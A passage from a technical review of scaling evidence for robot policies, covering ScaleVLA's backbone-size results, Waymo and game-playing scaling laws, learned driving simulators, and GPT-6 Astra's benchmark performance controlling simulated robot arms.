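Success on RoboCasa barely changes among the smaller backbones, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, then rises by nine points or more at 552 billion. Each of the smaller backbones' scores comes from 1,200 trials, with a margin of error of about three points, so a substantial gain among them would have been visible. With only 30 demonstrations per task, the smaller backbones score between 22% and 26%, and the largest scores 31%.

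On LIBERO-PRO, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL does worse than the 2-billion-parameter version. It succeeds more often when objects in the Goal tasks are changed (44% against 38%), but only about half as often when the surroundings are changed (12% against 25%). On DexJoCo, the two smallest backbones differ by five points, more than the four points gained between 8 billion and 552 billion parameters. When the scene varies as well as the objects, every backbone scores between 20% and 25%.

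The 45.1% on LIBERO-PRO also leaves out the hardest tests. It averages three settings in which either the look of the objects or the surroundings changed. Zhou and colleagues found that policies did worst when objects moved or the task changed, but Yu and colleagues give no results for those changes. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded 72% of the time with changed objects and 18% with changed positions. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), a new policy scores 45.0% on position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. Those tests are much harder than the ones behind ScaleVLA's similar score.

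### The size curve with five demonstrations

ScaleVLA's advantage is largest when demonstrations are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO's Goal group with five demonstrations per task. The last column below gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in model size, so that unequal increases can be compared. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase, and going from 32 to 552 billion parameters is about 1.24.

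| Backbone | Success | Gain over the previous size | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.4% | | |
| 8 billion | 60.6% | 21.2 points | 35 points |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 0.6 points | 1 point |
| 552 billion | 77.4% | 16.2 points | 13 points |

A forecaster who saw only the first two rows would have predicted far better results for the 32-billion-parameter model than it achieved, and one who saw only the middle two would have concluded that increasing model size no longer helped.

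A power law fitted to the failure rates of the three smaller models predicts 77.1% success for the largest, almost exactly what it achieved. For the Long group with ten demonstrations per task, the same method predicts 75.4%, and the result was 75.0%. But it predicts 94% for the Goal group with ten demonstrations, where the result was 88%, and 51% for the Long group with five, where the result was 62%. These predictions are better than guessing, but much less precise than those of the language-model laws.

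The curve also depends on how long the policies train. All these policies trained for 5,000 steps. When Yu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter policy for 40,000 steps on the same five demonstrations, its success on the Goal tasks rose from 39.4% to 69.6%. The largest policy stayed near 77% however long it trained. If the two are compared after this longer training, the exponent for failures falls from about 0.18 to 0.05. So on these tasks, the large backbone mostly helps the policy learn faster. The large policy keeps more of its advantage on the Long group, where it succeeds 72% of the time after 20,000 steps, compared with 51% for the small one.

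Yu and colleagues emphasise that on the Goal tasks, the largest backbone trained on ten demonstrations per task beat a small one trained on 50, by 87.8% to 85.6%. The small backbone in that comparison was the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2. Qwen3-VL at the same size scored 90.4% with the full set of demonstrations, more than the largest backbone did with ten. On the Long tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, the 8-billion-parameter backbone did as well as the largest (87.2% and 86.8%).

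Small differences like these are weak evidence because each policy had only one training run. For example, ScaleVLA scored 90.2% on the Long group in one evaluation with the full data and 86.8% in another.

### What else changed along with the size

The model with 552 billion parameters differs from the others in family, age, architecture and training data, and any of these could have produced part of the gain.

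DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about a year newer than Qwen3-VL. Ye and colleagues gained four points on their humanoid by switching from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, but only one point by doubling Qwen3-VL from 4 to 8 billion parameters. A year of better training methods might therefore explain a good part of ScaleVLA's lead.

The parameter count is also a poor measure of how much computation a model does. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them at a time, while the smaller backbones use all of theirs. A chart of success against parameters in use would therefore have a different shape from one that uses total parameters.

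The largest backbone also receives more input. In the RoboCasa timing tests, it typically processed 568 tokens per observation, while the smaller ones processed 212. If the extra tokens carry finer image detail, they could help with precise work regardless of the model's size. OpenVLA reports that larger images brought no improvement, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the robots in that study mostly picked up and placed objects, which requires less detail than fitting a plug into a socket.

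ScaleVLA freezes every backbone, which may be the most serious problem with its comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing the vision encoder roughly halved the SimplerEnv success rates of some small models, so ScaleVLA's smaller backbones may be performing well below what they could do after ordinary training. Ye and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter backbone along with its action head and reached 97.8% on LIBERO, slightly above the 96.1% of the frozen 552-billion-parameter model. Their policy trained for longer and on more data, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a company that can afford to train a small backbone properly may gain less from a large frozen one than the table suggests.

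A cleaner test would compare several sizes of one recent model family, with the same number of image tokens for each size, training continued until the success rate stops rising, and every run repeated a few times. Experiments within one family have so far gone up to 55 billion parameters. Apart from RT-2's, they show little consistent gain in simulation beyond 4 billion.

Either size or better training could have made DeepSeek's features more useful. Either way, a newer general model gave a better policy with the same robot data, so the cause may not matter much for whether robots will benefit from progress in general models. It matters a great deal, however, for extrapolating the size curve to the next model.

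### Plugging in a charger

Yu and colleagues also tested three backbones on a physical robot with two arms. In the task, one arm picks up a phone charger and hands it to the other, which lines up the plug with a power strip, pushes it in and lets go. They used 171 full demonstrations and 132 recordings of the insertion alone, keeping a small part for validation and training on the rest.

The third backbone, from π0.5, is much smaller than DeepSeek's model, but Physical Intelligence had already trained it on large amounts of robot data. All three policies used the same new action head.

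| Backbone | Charger near its usual place | Charger or power strip moved | Median time to insert the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5's backbone | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

With only ten trials per policy, a gap as wide as 4 against 9 would appear about 6% of the time even if the smallest and largest backbones were equally good. Adding the trials with moved objects brings the totals to 9 and 17 out of 25, which is slightly stronger evidence that the difference is real. The largest backbone, at 17 out of 25, is statistically indistinguishable from π0.5's backbone, at 15 out of 25.

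That near-tie weakens the case that larger general models alone will bring large gains. A small backbone with robot pretraining succeeded almost as often as a general model with 552 billion parameters. Nobody has combined robot pretraining with a general model of that size, so we don't know whether the benefits would add up.

One part of the result is still encouraging for the backbone claim. When the charger was near its usual place, every failure happened during insertion, so the largest backbone's lead came from the most delicate part of the task. Brohan and colleagues had expected web pretraining to give robots new concepts but not new movements. Better visual features may also help a robot perform learned movements more accurately, although the extra image tokens could explain the lead instead.

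As in Cowling's trials, validation action error did not reflect this difference. It was 0.0095 for the smallest backbone and 0.0094 for the largest.

### Speed and cost

ScaleVLA's backbone has 276 times as many parameters as that of the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 policy, but ScaleVLA took less than twice as long to produce an action chunk. Their median times in the RoboCasa timing tests were 216 and 115 milliseconds. The action head accounts for about 70 milliseconds in both, while the backbone's time roughly triples, from 45 to 141 milliseconds. The increase is this small because the larger backbone uses only some of its parameters at a time, skips the layers that would write text, and runs on four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips instead of one.

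RT-2 at 55 billion parameters produced one to three single movements a second. ScaleVLA can produce 4.6 eight-movement chunks a second, or about 37 movements. Slowness is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out a very large backbone for ordinary handling tasks. On the physical robot, ScaleVLA had the slowest responses of the three policies (384 milliseconds per chunk, including the network) but finished the charger task fastest, with a median time of 114 seconds against 132 and 147 for the others, because it spent less time fumbling with the plug.

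The remaining obstacle is the computing hardware required. Running four chips for 216 milliseconds uses about 7.5 times as much chip time per chunk as running one chip for 115 milliseconds. A robot can't easily carry four H200s, so it would need a reliable connection to a data centre, as the largest RT-2 did in 2023.

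## Scaling studies in driving, video games and learned simulators

People have to deliberately record almost every hour of robot-arm data, whereas a car can log its movements whenever somebody drives it and a video game can log every button press. Studies of driving and games therefore show how well action prediction scales when data is plentiful. They mostly train models from scratch, so they are better evidence about the robot-data claim than about the value of a larger general model.

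### Waymo's driving study

The largest driving study comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, more than 2,000 times the estimated 190 hours in Lin and colleagues' robot experiments.

The models take as input the road layout and five seconds of history for the traffic lights and nearby road users, rather than camera images. They predict how eight road users, including Waymo's own car, will move over the next 11 seconds. Like language models, they generate one token at a time, but each token represents a small movement across a flat map.

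The researchers trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, using seven compute budgets, and found the best model size for each budget. The error of these best models followed a power law with a floor. The best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew with compute C as follows:

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 4.3 times as large and be trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

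The absolute sizes differ far more. At the same compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn the rarer manoeuvres, and because driving probably requires less stored knowledge than language does.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested whether better prediction led to better driving. After a little extra training to follow a route, each model drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided with something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as pretraining compute grew, although the researchers caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law. Waymo claims in its summary of the study, *New Insights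 for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, that this suggests real-world driving will improve too, but the test took place entirely in simulation.

This is compatible with the mismatch between prediction error and success in Cowling's ball-sorting experiment, because that experiment compared different kinds of policy, while Waymo scaled up a single design. Prediction error seems to be a reasonable guide to how one design improves as it grows, but a poor way to choose between designs.

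Baniodeh and colleagues also used Waymo's data to test learning by watching. They trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the movements of Waymo's car. Ten observed miles helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. This is encouraging for companies that train robots on video of people, but their task is much harder because a human hand is quite different from a gripper. Other cars move much like Waymo's car, and Waymo's own sensors recorded all the observed traffic.

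As with robot arms, the variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the 2024 ONE-Drive study found that adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

### How the set-up changes the best model size

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained models for two tasks on about 75,000 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. In imitation learning, the model predicts the player's next controller input. In world modelling, it predicts the next image from earlier images and inputs, so it learns to simulate the game.

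Error followed power laws in both tasks, but the best way to use extra compute varied widely. It depended partly on the tokenizer, the software that turns each image into tokens.

| Task | Form of each image | Best model size | Best amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling | 256 tokens | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| World modelling | 540 tokens | C^0.62 | C^0.37 |
| Imitation | 540 tokens | C^0.32 | C^0.68 |
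| Imitation | One list of numbers | C^0.66 | C^0.34 |

Suppose a laboratory has 100 times more compute for imitation learning. With 540 tokens per image, the exponent of 0.32 implies a model 4.4 times larger and 23 times as much data. With one list of numbers per image, the exponent of 0.66 implies a model 21 times larger and 4.8 times as much data. The true difference between the two designs may be smaller, because Pearce and colleagues had to estimate the 0.32 with a less reliable method. That method gives 0.47 for the design with one list of numbers per image, which implies a model 8.7 times larger.

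The two tasks differ because imitation provides much less feedback per example. Each example has 540 image tokens and 16 controller tokens. A world model gets feedback on the image tokens, which are 97% of the total, and an imitation model gets it on the controller tokens, which are 3%. A controller input is also less specific than a patch of an image, since a player may run forward to chase an enemy or to escape one. With a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, the best imitation model had 11 million parameters and the best world model had 110 million.

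Pearce and colleagues reproduced this effect with tiny language models trained on Shakespeare. When they scored a model on one character in 16, and only on predicting which of two groups that character belonged to, the exponent for the best model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

The form of the images also affects how much computation a model does for each action. A model that reads 556 tokens before each action does about 556 times as much computation as one of equal size that reads a single list of numbers, so it can learn more complicated behaviour before it needs more parameters.

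VLAs also process hundreds of image tokens to predict a few movements. If the same reasoning applies, robotics labs should put more of their extra compute into training examples, and less into model size, than language-model labs do. But these experiments don't show how a VLA's pretrained backbone changes this split.

Pearce and colleagues tested their world-modelling law by training an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute used to fit the law. The best model size and amount of data were close to the predictions. They also found power laws in 14 days of recordings from a robot arm.

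However, they measured prediction error and never tested how well the models played. They argue that error is a good substitute for performance when a model sees each example only once, and point to simpler games in which the correlation between error and score was stronger than −0.94. That argument is less useful in robotics, where laboratories often train on the same few demonstrations many times.

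### When the measure is a game score

In reinforcement learning, choosing what to measure is difficult. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20, so its score can jump when its skill improves only slightly.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced an agent's score with its "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach that score. This measure followed a power law in model size and amount of play. But it can't predict a score that no model has yet reached, because nobody knows how much compute that score requires. As in Waymo's later study, the best models were much smaller than language models trained with the same compute.

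Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used Elo ratings instead, which come from chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. For Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, they fitted this law:

Elo = 224 × log10(C) − 1987

Each tenfold increase in compute should add 224 rating points, enough for an agent to beat one trained with a tenth of the compute on about 78% of levels. The researchers fitted the law to agents trained with up to 10^17 operations, then used it to plan a run 100 times larger. They predicted that the resulting agent would have a rating of 2,267, and its actual rating was 2,186. It scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark, where the previous record was 20.6%.

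The overall prediction was good, but in the last step, from 10^18 to 10^19 operations, the best rating rose by only about 100 points, less than half of what the law implies. One step is not enough to tell whether progress was levelling off.

At one point in Craftax, a smaller model also overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward. In their view, this freed capacity for the new skill, so extra parameters helped less than extra practice. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every kind of reinforcement learning.

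Robots can't practise on this scale. The record-setting Craftax agent trained on 135 billion frames. A robot acting 50 times a second would need about 86 years to collect that many.

### Learning the simulator from recordings

A learned simulator might supply some of this practice, if it is accurate enough. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate driving video. They fitted scaling laws to models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, then trained one with 9 billion. Its error was 0.0781, about 4% higher than the predicted 0.0753.

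That percentage makes the prediction look better than it was, because most of the error is the floor. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.0828. The law predicted that the larger model's error would be 0.0075 lower, but it was only 0.0047 lower, less than two-thirds of the predicted improvement. Besnier and colleagues had to lower the learning rate to keep the largest run stable, which may explain the shortfall.

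Their most useful result for robotics is that repeating data raised the error only slightly. They trained a 135-million-parameter model for the same length of time on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. Cutting the data from 5,500 hours to 55, which meant repeating each clip almost 200 times, raised the error from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Halving the model's size would raise it slightly more. They suspect that repetition works so well because the training method adds new random noise to each clip every time. Many robot action heads train in a similar way, so laboratories may be able to reuse their recordings more than they expect, although this experiment tested only video.

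The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) combines driving data with broader knowledge of the world. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on recordings from the company's own fleet learns from too little experience.

### From cars to robot arms

Driving well partly means avoiding contact, but a robot arm has to touch things to be useful. *RoboJEPA* gives some idea of how much harder contact is to learn. To control a robot, a planner tests many sequences of movements in one of the paper's predictive models and chooses the sequence whose predicted camera view looks most like a picture of the goal.

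In simulated kitchens, models could move an arm to a chosen position after about 10^20 training operations and steer it around an obstacle after about 10^21. No model pushed an object towards its target until about 10^22, so the simplest form of contact took roughly 100 times as much compute as free movement. A push only had to move the object in the right direction to count as a success.

The 8-billion-parameter model also outperformed the 4-billion-parameter model on a physical arm. It succeeded in 67% of grasping trials (versus 60%), 50% of lifting trials (versus 30%) and 27% of pick-and-place trials (versus 21%). The largest models' prediction errors were already close to the minimum estimated by the fitted curve, so further gains in prediction may be small without more data or better training.

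Training for longer predictions lowered that floor. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, some smaller ones avoided the obstacle better than larger ones. Larger models did better after the researchers extended the predictions to ten steps and added sharper images. An apparent limit to scaling can therefore be a fault in the training method.

Robots also have many different bodies. Waymo's models control one kind of vehicle along a path on a flat map, and all *Bleeding Edge* players use the same controls. RoboJEPA's data came from 12 types of robot with 26 forms of command, and prediction error still followed a smooth curve. This is good evidence that mixing robot types does not prevent scaling. But the models learned a separate way of processing commands for each type, and the physical tests used a type already in the training data, so the results don't show how much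 a new type of robot would benefit.

The gap between robotics and driving in the amount of data is shrinking. Generalist AI has trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects, slightly more than the 447,000 hours Waymo used. But all of Waymo's data was for one task, and the same amount spread evenly over 1,000 household tasks would leave only 447 hours for each. Driving data is also expensive to collect, and privacy rules limit its use, as Besnier and colleagues point out.

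In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which has plenty of action data, credits scaling laws for some of the benefits of its move to fewer, larger models. But it uses vision-language models only for advice, such as interpreting a police officer's hand signals, because it finds them too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to control the car. Smaller models trained to copy larger ones do the driving, and a separate safety system checks every planned path.

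Other companies disagree about how much of this engineering is necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo has a commercial interest in defending its more elaborate system, and it published its lessons a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A slow model is also a much bigger problem on a motorway than at a workbench, where a robot arm can usually stop and wait for the model's output.

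## A general model controlling simulated robots: GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks

Most simulated tests don't penalize slow models, because the simulator pauses while the model works out its next move. Anthropic does this in its own tests of general models so that slow reactions do not dominate the results. These tests show whether a model can choose the right movements with unlimited time for each one. The general-model claim requires at least this ability.

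OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted it for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Within weeks, several research groups had connected it to simulated robots. None of them changed the model's weights, so their results show what it can do without further training, although Vedder says its pretraining already included recordings of remotely operated robots.

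### How the model moves a robot arm

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot working at a table. Most of the tasks are beyond today's specialised robot models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes in detail the harness Astra used to control the robot.

A trial begins with a written description of the robot, the instruction (such as picking up a pair of scissors) and a list of the stages that earn partial credit. On each turn, the harness sends Astra three camera images (one from the robot's head and one from each wrist), the current position of both grippers and the number of steps left. Astra replies with a command containing up to 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for the gripper's position in metres, three for its rotation, and one for how far it is open. Any number Astra leaves out stays unchanged.

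Conventional software then calculates joint movements that bring the gripper to its target. If the target is out of reach, Astra gets an error message and the robot stays still. Otherwise the simulator carries out the movement, and the next images show the result. The harness reports how far the gripper landed from its target, for instance 20 millimetres. This cycle continues for up to 100 turns, or until the steps run out. Astra receives no object positions or distances, so it must estimate them from the images. The simulator determines whether the task is complete.

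A model can also write a program that reads the sensors and controls the robot's movements. To play a simulated piano, Astra wrote code that sent commands to 45 joints in two robot hands 20 times a second, and it revised the code after practice runs. Choosing each movement separately would have taken Astra thousands of turns.

The information the harness gives the model affects the results. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and camera angles. Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials with images alone, 60% when it also had the cameras' positions and lens settings, and 67.5% with a map of the distance to every surface. With 40 trials per setting, some of this difference could be chance. In three examples, Astra's own distance estimates were off by 1.9 to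 3.8 centimetres on average. Errors of that size may not matter for picking up a bowl, but inserting a peg with 5 millimetres of clearance would require several corrections.

Another of their experiments seems to weaken Brooks's objection about missing touch data. On five tasks with simulated touch sensors, Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone. Success rose to 30% when it also received the sensor readings as pictures, and to 50% when it received the forces as written numbers. A general model can therefore make some use of touch if the measurements come in a familiar form, although half the trials with written numbers still failed.

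### RoboDojo without demonstrations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, some of whom belong to the RoboDojo team, ran Astra through the benchmark's official protocol of 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials on average, more than any of the 40 specialised policies then on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3%.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
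| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average of the groups | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The comparison is fair in that Astra and the specialised policies had the same step limits, but Astra also received written task descriptions that the other policies did not. Its lead depends entirely on the open-ended group, without which DM0.5 is ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

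The open-ended group is still worth counting because household robots will often face tasks for which they have no demonstrations. RoboDojo supplies none for this group, so a specialised policy has nothing to imitate. The general model did best, relative to its rivals, on these tasks.

Results on single tasks differ even more. Astra arranged blocks to make the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while the best specialised policy did so in 4.7%. It solved written equations by moving objects in 40% of trials, a task at which no specialised policy ever succeeded. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialised policy, and in one failure it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Astra completed none of its 50 trials of a mahjong task, though in one it correctly picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play. The best specialised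 policy completed 90%.

The harness cannot explain Astra's successes by itself, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of trials through the same one.

Astra's ability to look again after each movement seems to matter a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved and altered the images or the robot's movements without explaining the change. Astra still succeeded in all eight scenes with the images upside down and in six with them mirrored. It succeeded in four with the directions of movement reversed, and in one of those trials it noted that its estimate of forward and back was reversed. It succeeded in three when the researchers shifted every movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres. Eight easy scenes are a small sample, but a policy that never corrected its movements could hardly have succeeded under the last two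 conditions.

### How much comes from demonstrations and how much from extra steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, from October 2026, tests a much wider range of tasks. Its 12 benchmarks cover areas including robot arms, humanoids, robot hands, household chores and navigation. The researchers kept Astra's weights fixed but changed two other conditions, which account for many of its highest scores.

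First, Astra could learn in context from a benchmark's training demonstrations, if the benchmark provided them. For each task, it wrote a knowledge package containing instructions, example movements, reference pictures, small Python programs, and advice on checking results and recovering from mistakes. The researchers then froze the package and used it in every trial, and Astra could not carry anything over from one trial to the next.

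Astra adapted the recorded movements instead of replaying them. When it had to load a box with two robot hands, for example, the height of the work surface differed from that in the demonstrations by four to five centimetres. Astra compensated for the difference while keeping the same two-handed grip.

The researchers also let trials run for up to ten times the benchmark's official number of steps. The simulator did not reset the scene, so Astra had to continue from whatever state its earlier mistakes had left. The table separates the two changes where the published figures allow it.

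| Benchmark | Official limit, no demonstrations | Official limit, with demonstrations | Ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 15.6% | 29.7% | 81.9%, with demonstrations |
| SIMPLE (humanoid tasks) | 70.8% | 90.8% | over 95%, with demonstrations |
| RoboLab | 57.1% | none supplied | 69.2%, no demonstrations |

The first two figures for RoboDojo come from a separate comparison of harnesses, and the first two for SIMPLE cover only four tasks. Demonstrations accounted for most of the gain on SIMPLE, but on RoboDojo they added about 14 percentage points and the extra steps added another 52.

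The 52-point gain came from giving more steps to a model that already had knowledge packages, which may have made the extra steps more useful by including advice on recovery. The longer step limit turned about three quarters of the failed trials into successes on RoboDojo, but only about 28% on RoboLab, where Astra had no demonstrations. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the packages and the longer limit reinforce each other.

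The official time limits are also tight for a controller that moves, looks and corrects itself. RoboDojo allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, depending on the task. Demonstrators who can see the whole scene rarely need to stop and try again, and policies trained on their recordings learn to move the same way.

Even so, Astra's 81.9% success rate with ten times the official number of steps is well below what ten independent attempts would give. If each attempt of the official length had a 30% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 97% of the time. Astra's rate is lower partly because some early mistakes ruin the rest of the trial.

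The published results that the researchers compare with Astra's all used the official step limit. At that limit, Astra with knowledge packages matched or beat the best published result on most of the 12 benchmarks, and nearly doubled it on DexJoCo, the benchmark for two robot hands. Astra's scores of 81.9% on RoboDojo and 87.3% on DexJoCo can't be compared directly with the published results, because Astra had ten times as many steps as the specialised models. Some of those models would probably have scored higher with more steps too, so part of the gap comes from the difference in step limits.

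With the longer limit, Astra also exceeded 95% on the LIBERO benchmarks, including the much harder LIBERO-PRO.

### When demonstrations help and when they hurt

Two other studies give conflicting results on demonstrations. Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested Astra on five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 trials for each way of presenting an example.

| What Astra saw of the example | Success |
|---|---|
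| Nothing | 64% |
| First and last pictures | 46% |
| A sequence of pictures | 64% |
| A written description of the steps | 78% |
| Pictures and recorded movements | 82% |
| Pictures, movements and description | 86% |

Pictures alone did not help. In one task, Astra used them to find the correct bowl but then tried to grasp it from an angle that the cabinet blocked. With a written description, it found a workable approach. In another task, Astra kept reaching into a microwave from above and hitting the door. After it saw a recorded movement, it turned the arm and succeeded.

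On RoboDojo, by contrast, demonstrations made Astra worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 340 trials with and without a single demonstration from a different layout of the same task. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with a demonstration made up of pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with one in text. The first drop could be due to chance, but the second is too large for that.

Task difficulty probably explains part of this disagreement. An example can show Astra which way to approach a microwave, but it cannot make Astra's distance estimates accurate enough to insert a test tube. On tasks that Astra had never completed by itself, examples with pictures led to two successes in 150 trials, and text examples led to none. Astra may also have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout.

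Knowledge packages may have helped on the same benchmark, RoboDojo, because they draw on many demonstrations and include programs for adapting them. Zhou, Hou and colleagues also gave Astra fuller demonstrations on RoboDojo and measured 26.9% success, close to the 29.7% with knowledge packages. They ran only ten trials per task, but two groups got similar results with different harnesses, which makes both figures more believable.

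### RoboLab, where there is nothing to study

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Nvidia, presents a simulated benchmark for policies meant to handle many tasks. The benchmark supplies no training demonstrations for its tasks, so it tests the general-model claim fairly directly. Its standard task set is RoboLab-120.

Nvidia's study of the model, *Astranomy*, reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on RoboLab-120, compared with 51.0% for specialised policies. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) gives the same figure for Astra working through Codex, OpenAI's software for writing and running code. When Astra generated the robot's commands directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time. Huxiu adds that Astra did about as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, which fits its good results on open-ended tasks.

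These figures are higher than the 57.1% in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, and 74.8% is also higher than the 69.2% that study reports with ten times the steps. The choice of harness can therefore matter as much as a tenfold increase in steps. It also affects the comparison with specialised models. If 51.0% is the right figure for those models in both cases, Astra leads them by 24 points with the best harness and by only six with the weakest.

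Task selection matters at least as much. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the Chinese robotics company Galbot, reports 98% success on ten RoboLab tasks. Most of them required a single arm to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. Astra has nearly mastered that kind of task in simulation, but the 98% covers only those ten tasks, not the whole benchmark.

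### Sharing control with a specialised model

Galbot also tested Astra combined with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which proposes a sequence of 50 small movements. Astra either carries out the first few or substitutes a short correction, then looks at the scene again. On RoboDojo, 86% of the movements came from π0.5 and 14% from Astra.

| Test | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
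| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, success | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands, score out of 100 | 17 | 62 | 44 |

Sharing control with π0.5 helped Astra on RoboDojo, where π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of the tasks. Together they folded clothes in every trial, while Astra alone scored 40 out of 100. On RoboLab, π0.5 had no such training, and its proposals were of little use to Astra, which could already do the tasks. With 50 trials per method, the gap between 98% and 92% could easily be chance.

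Galbot chose six of its ten RoboDojo tasks from those on which π0.5 does worst, so the results probably exaggerate how much help π0.5 usually needs. The 16% for π0.5 alone comes from published scores that Galbot reweighted to match its selection of tasks. The comparison between Astra alone and Astra and π0.5 together is more reliable, because Galbot started both from identical scenes.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows, on the full range of RoboDojo groups, that success depends on how Astra and π0.5 are combined. When Astra only set intermediate goals for π0.5 to pursue, the pair succeeded 5.8% of the time, slightly less than the 6.9% of π0.5 alone. When Astra checked every proposed movement, success rose to 23.6%. Checking four movements at a time gave 25.8%, and adding knowledge packages gave 54.2%. A similar system then scored 49.2% on RoboDojo's public leaderboard.

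Astra's success also depends on the commands it can give. Without π0.5 or demonstrations, it succeeded 15.6% of the time when it named one gripper position per turn and 18.1% when it named a direction and distance. Requiring four movements at once lowered success to 11.4%. Letting it choose between one and four raised success to 20.0%, so it apparently has some ability to predict when it is safe to move without looking.

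Astra paired with a specialised model trained on robot recordings reached 54.2%, compared with 29.7% for Astra alone with the same kind of preparation. So the best simulated robot today would combine a general model with a specialised one. This is evidence against the idea that general models have made robot recordings unnecessary, at least for tasks with difficult contact.

### What still goes wrong

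Precise contact is one of Astra's clearest weaknesses. Zhou, Hou and colleagues designed the LIBERO-GeoMotion tasks, which have simple instructions but require the robot to align objects exactly or turn and move them at the same time. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. In RoboDojo, the precision group gained more than any other part of the benchmark from the longer step limit, so repeated attempts can make up for some of this imprecision.

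Moving an object within a robot hand is harder still, because the fingers have to change their contacts without letting go. In Galbot's comparison, Astra did worse than controllers trained by reinforcement learning for each task, starting from the same physical states. Even when it only had to pick an object up with a robot hand, Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted it with two fingers that could not support it.

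In whole-body control, Astra was again better at choosing where to go than at producing the movement. In Galbot's tests, it followed route instructions through simulated buildings with 92% success. But when it had to specify a humanoid's motion in detail, it failed all five attempts at an obstacle course.

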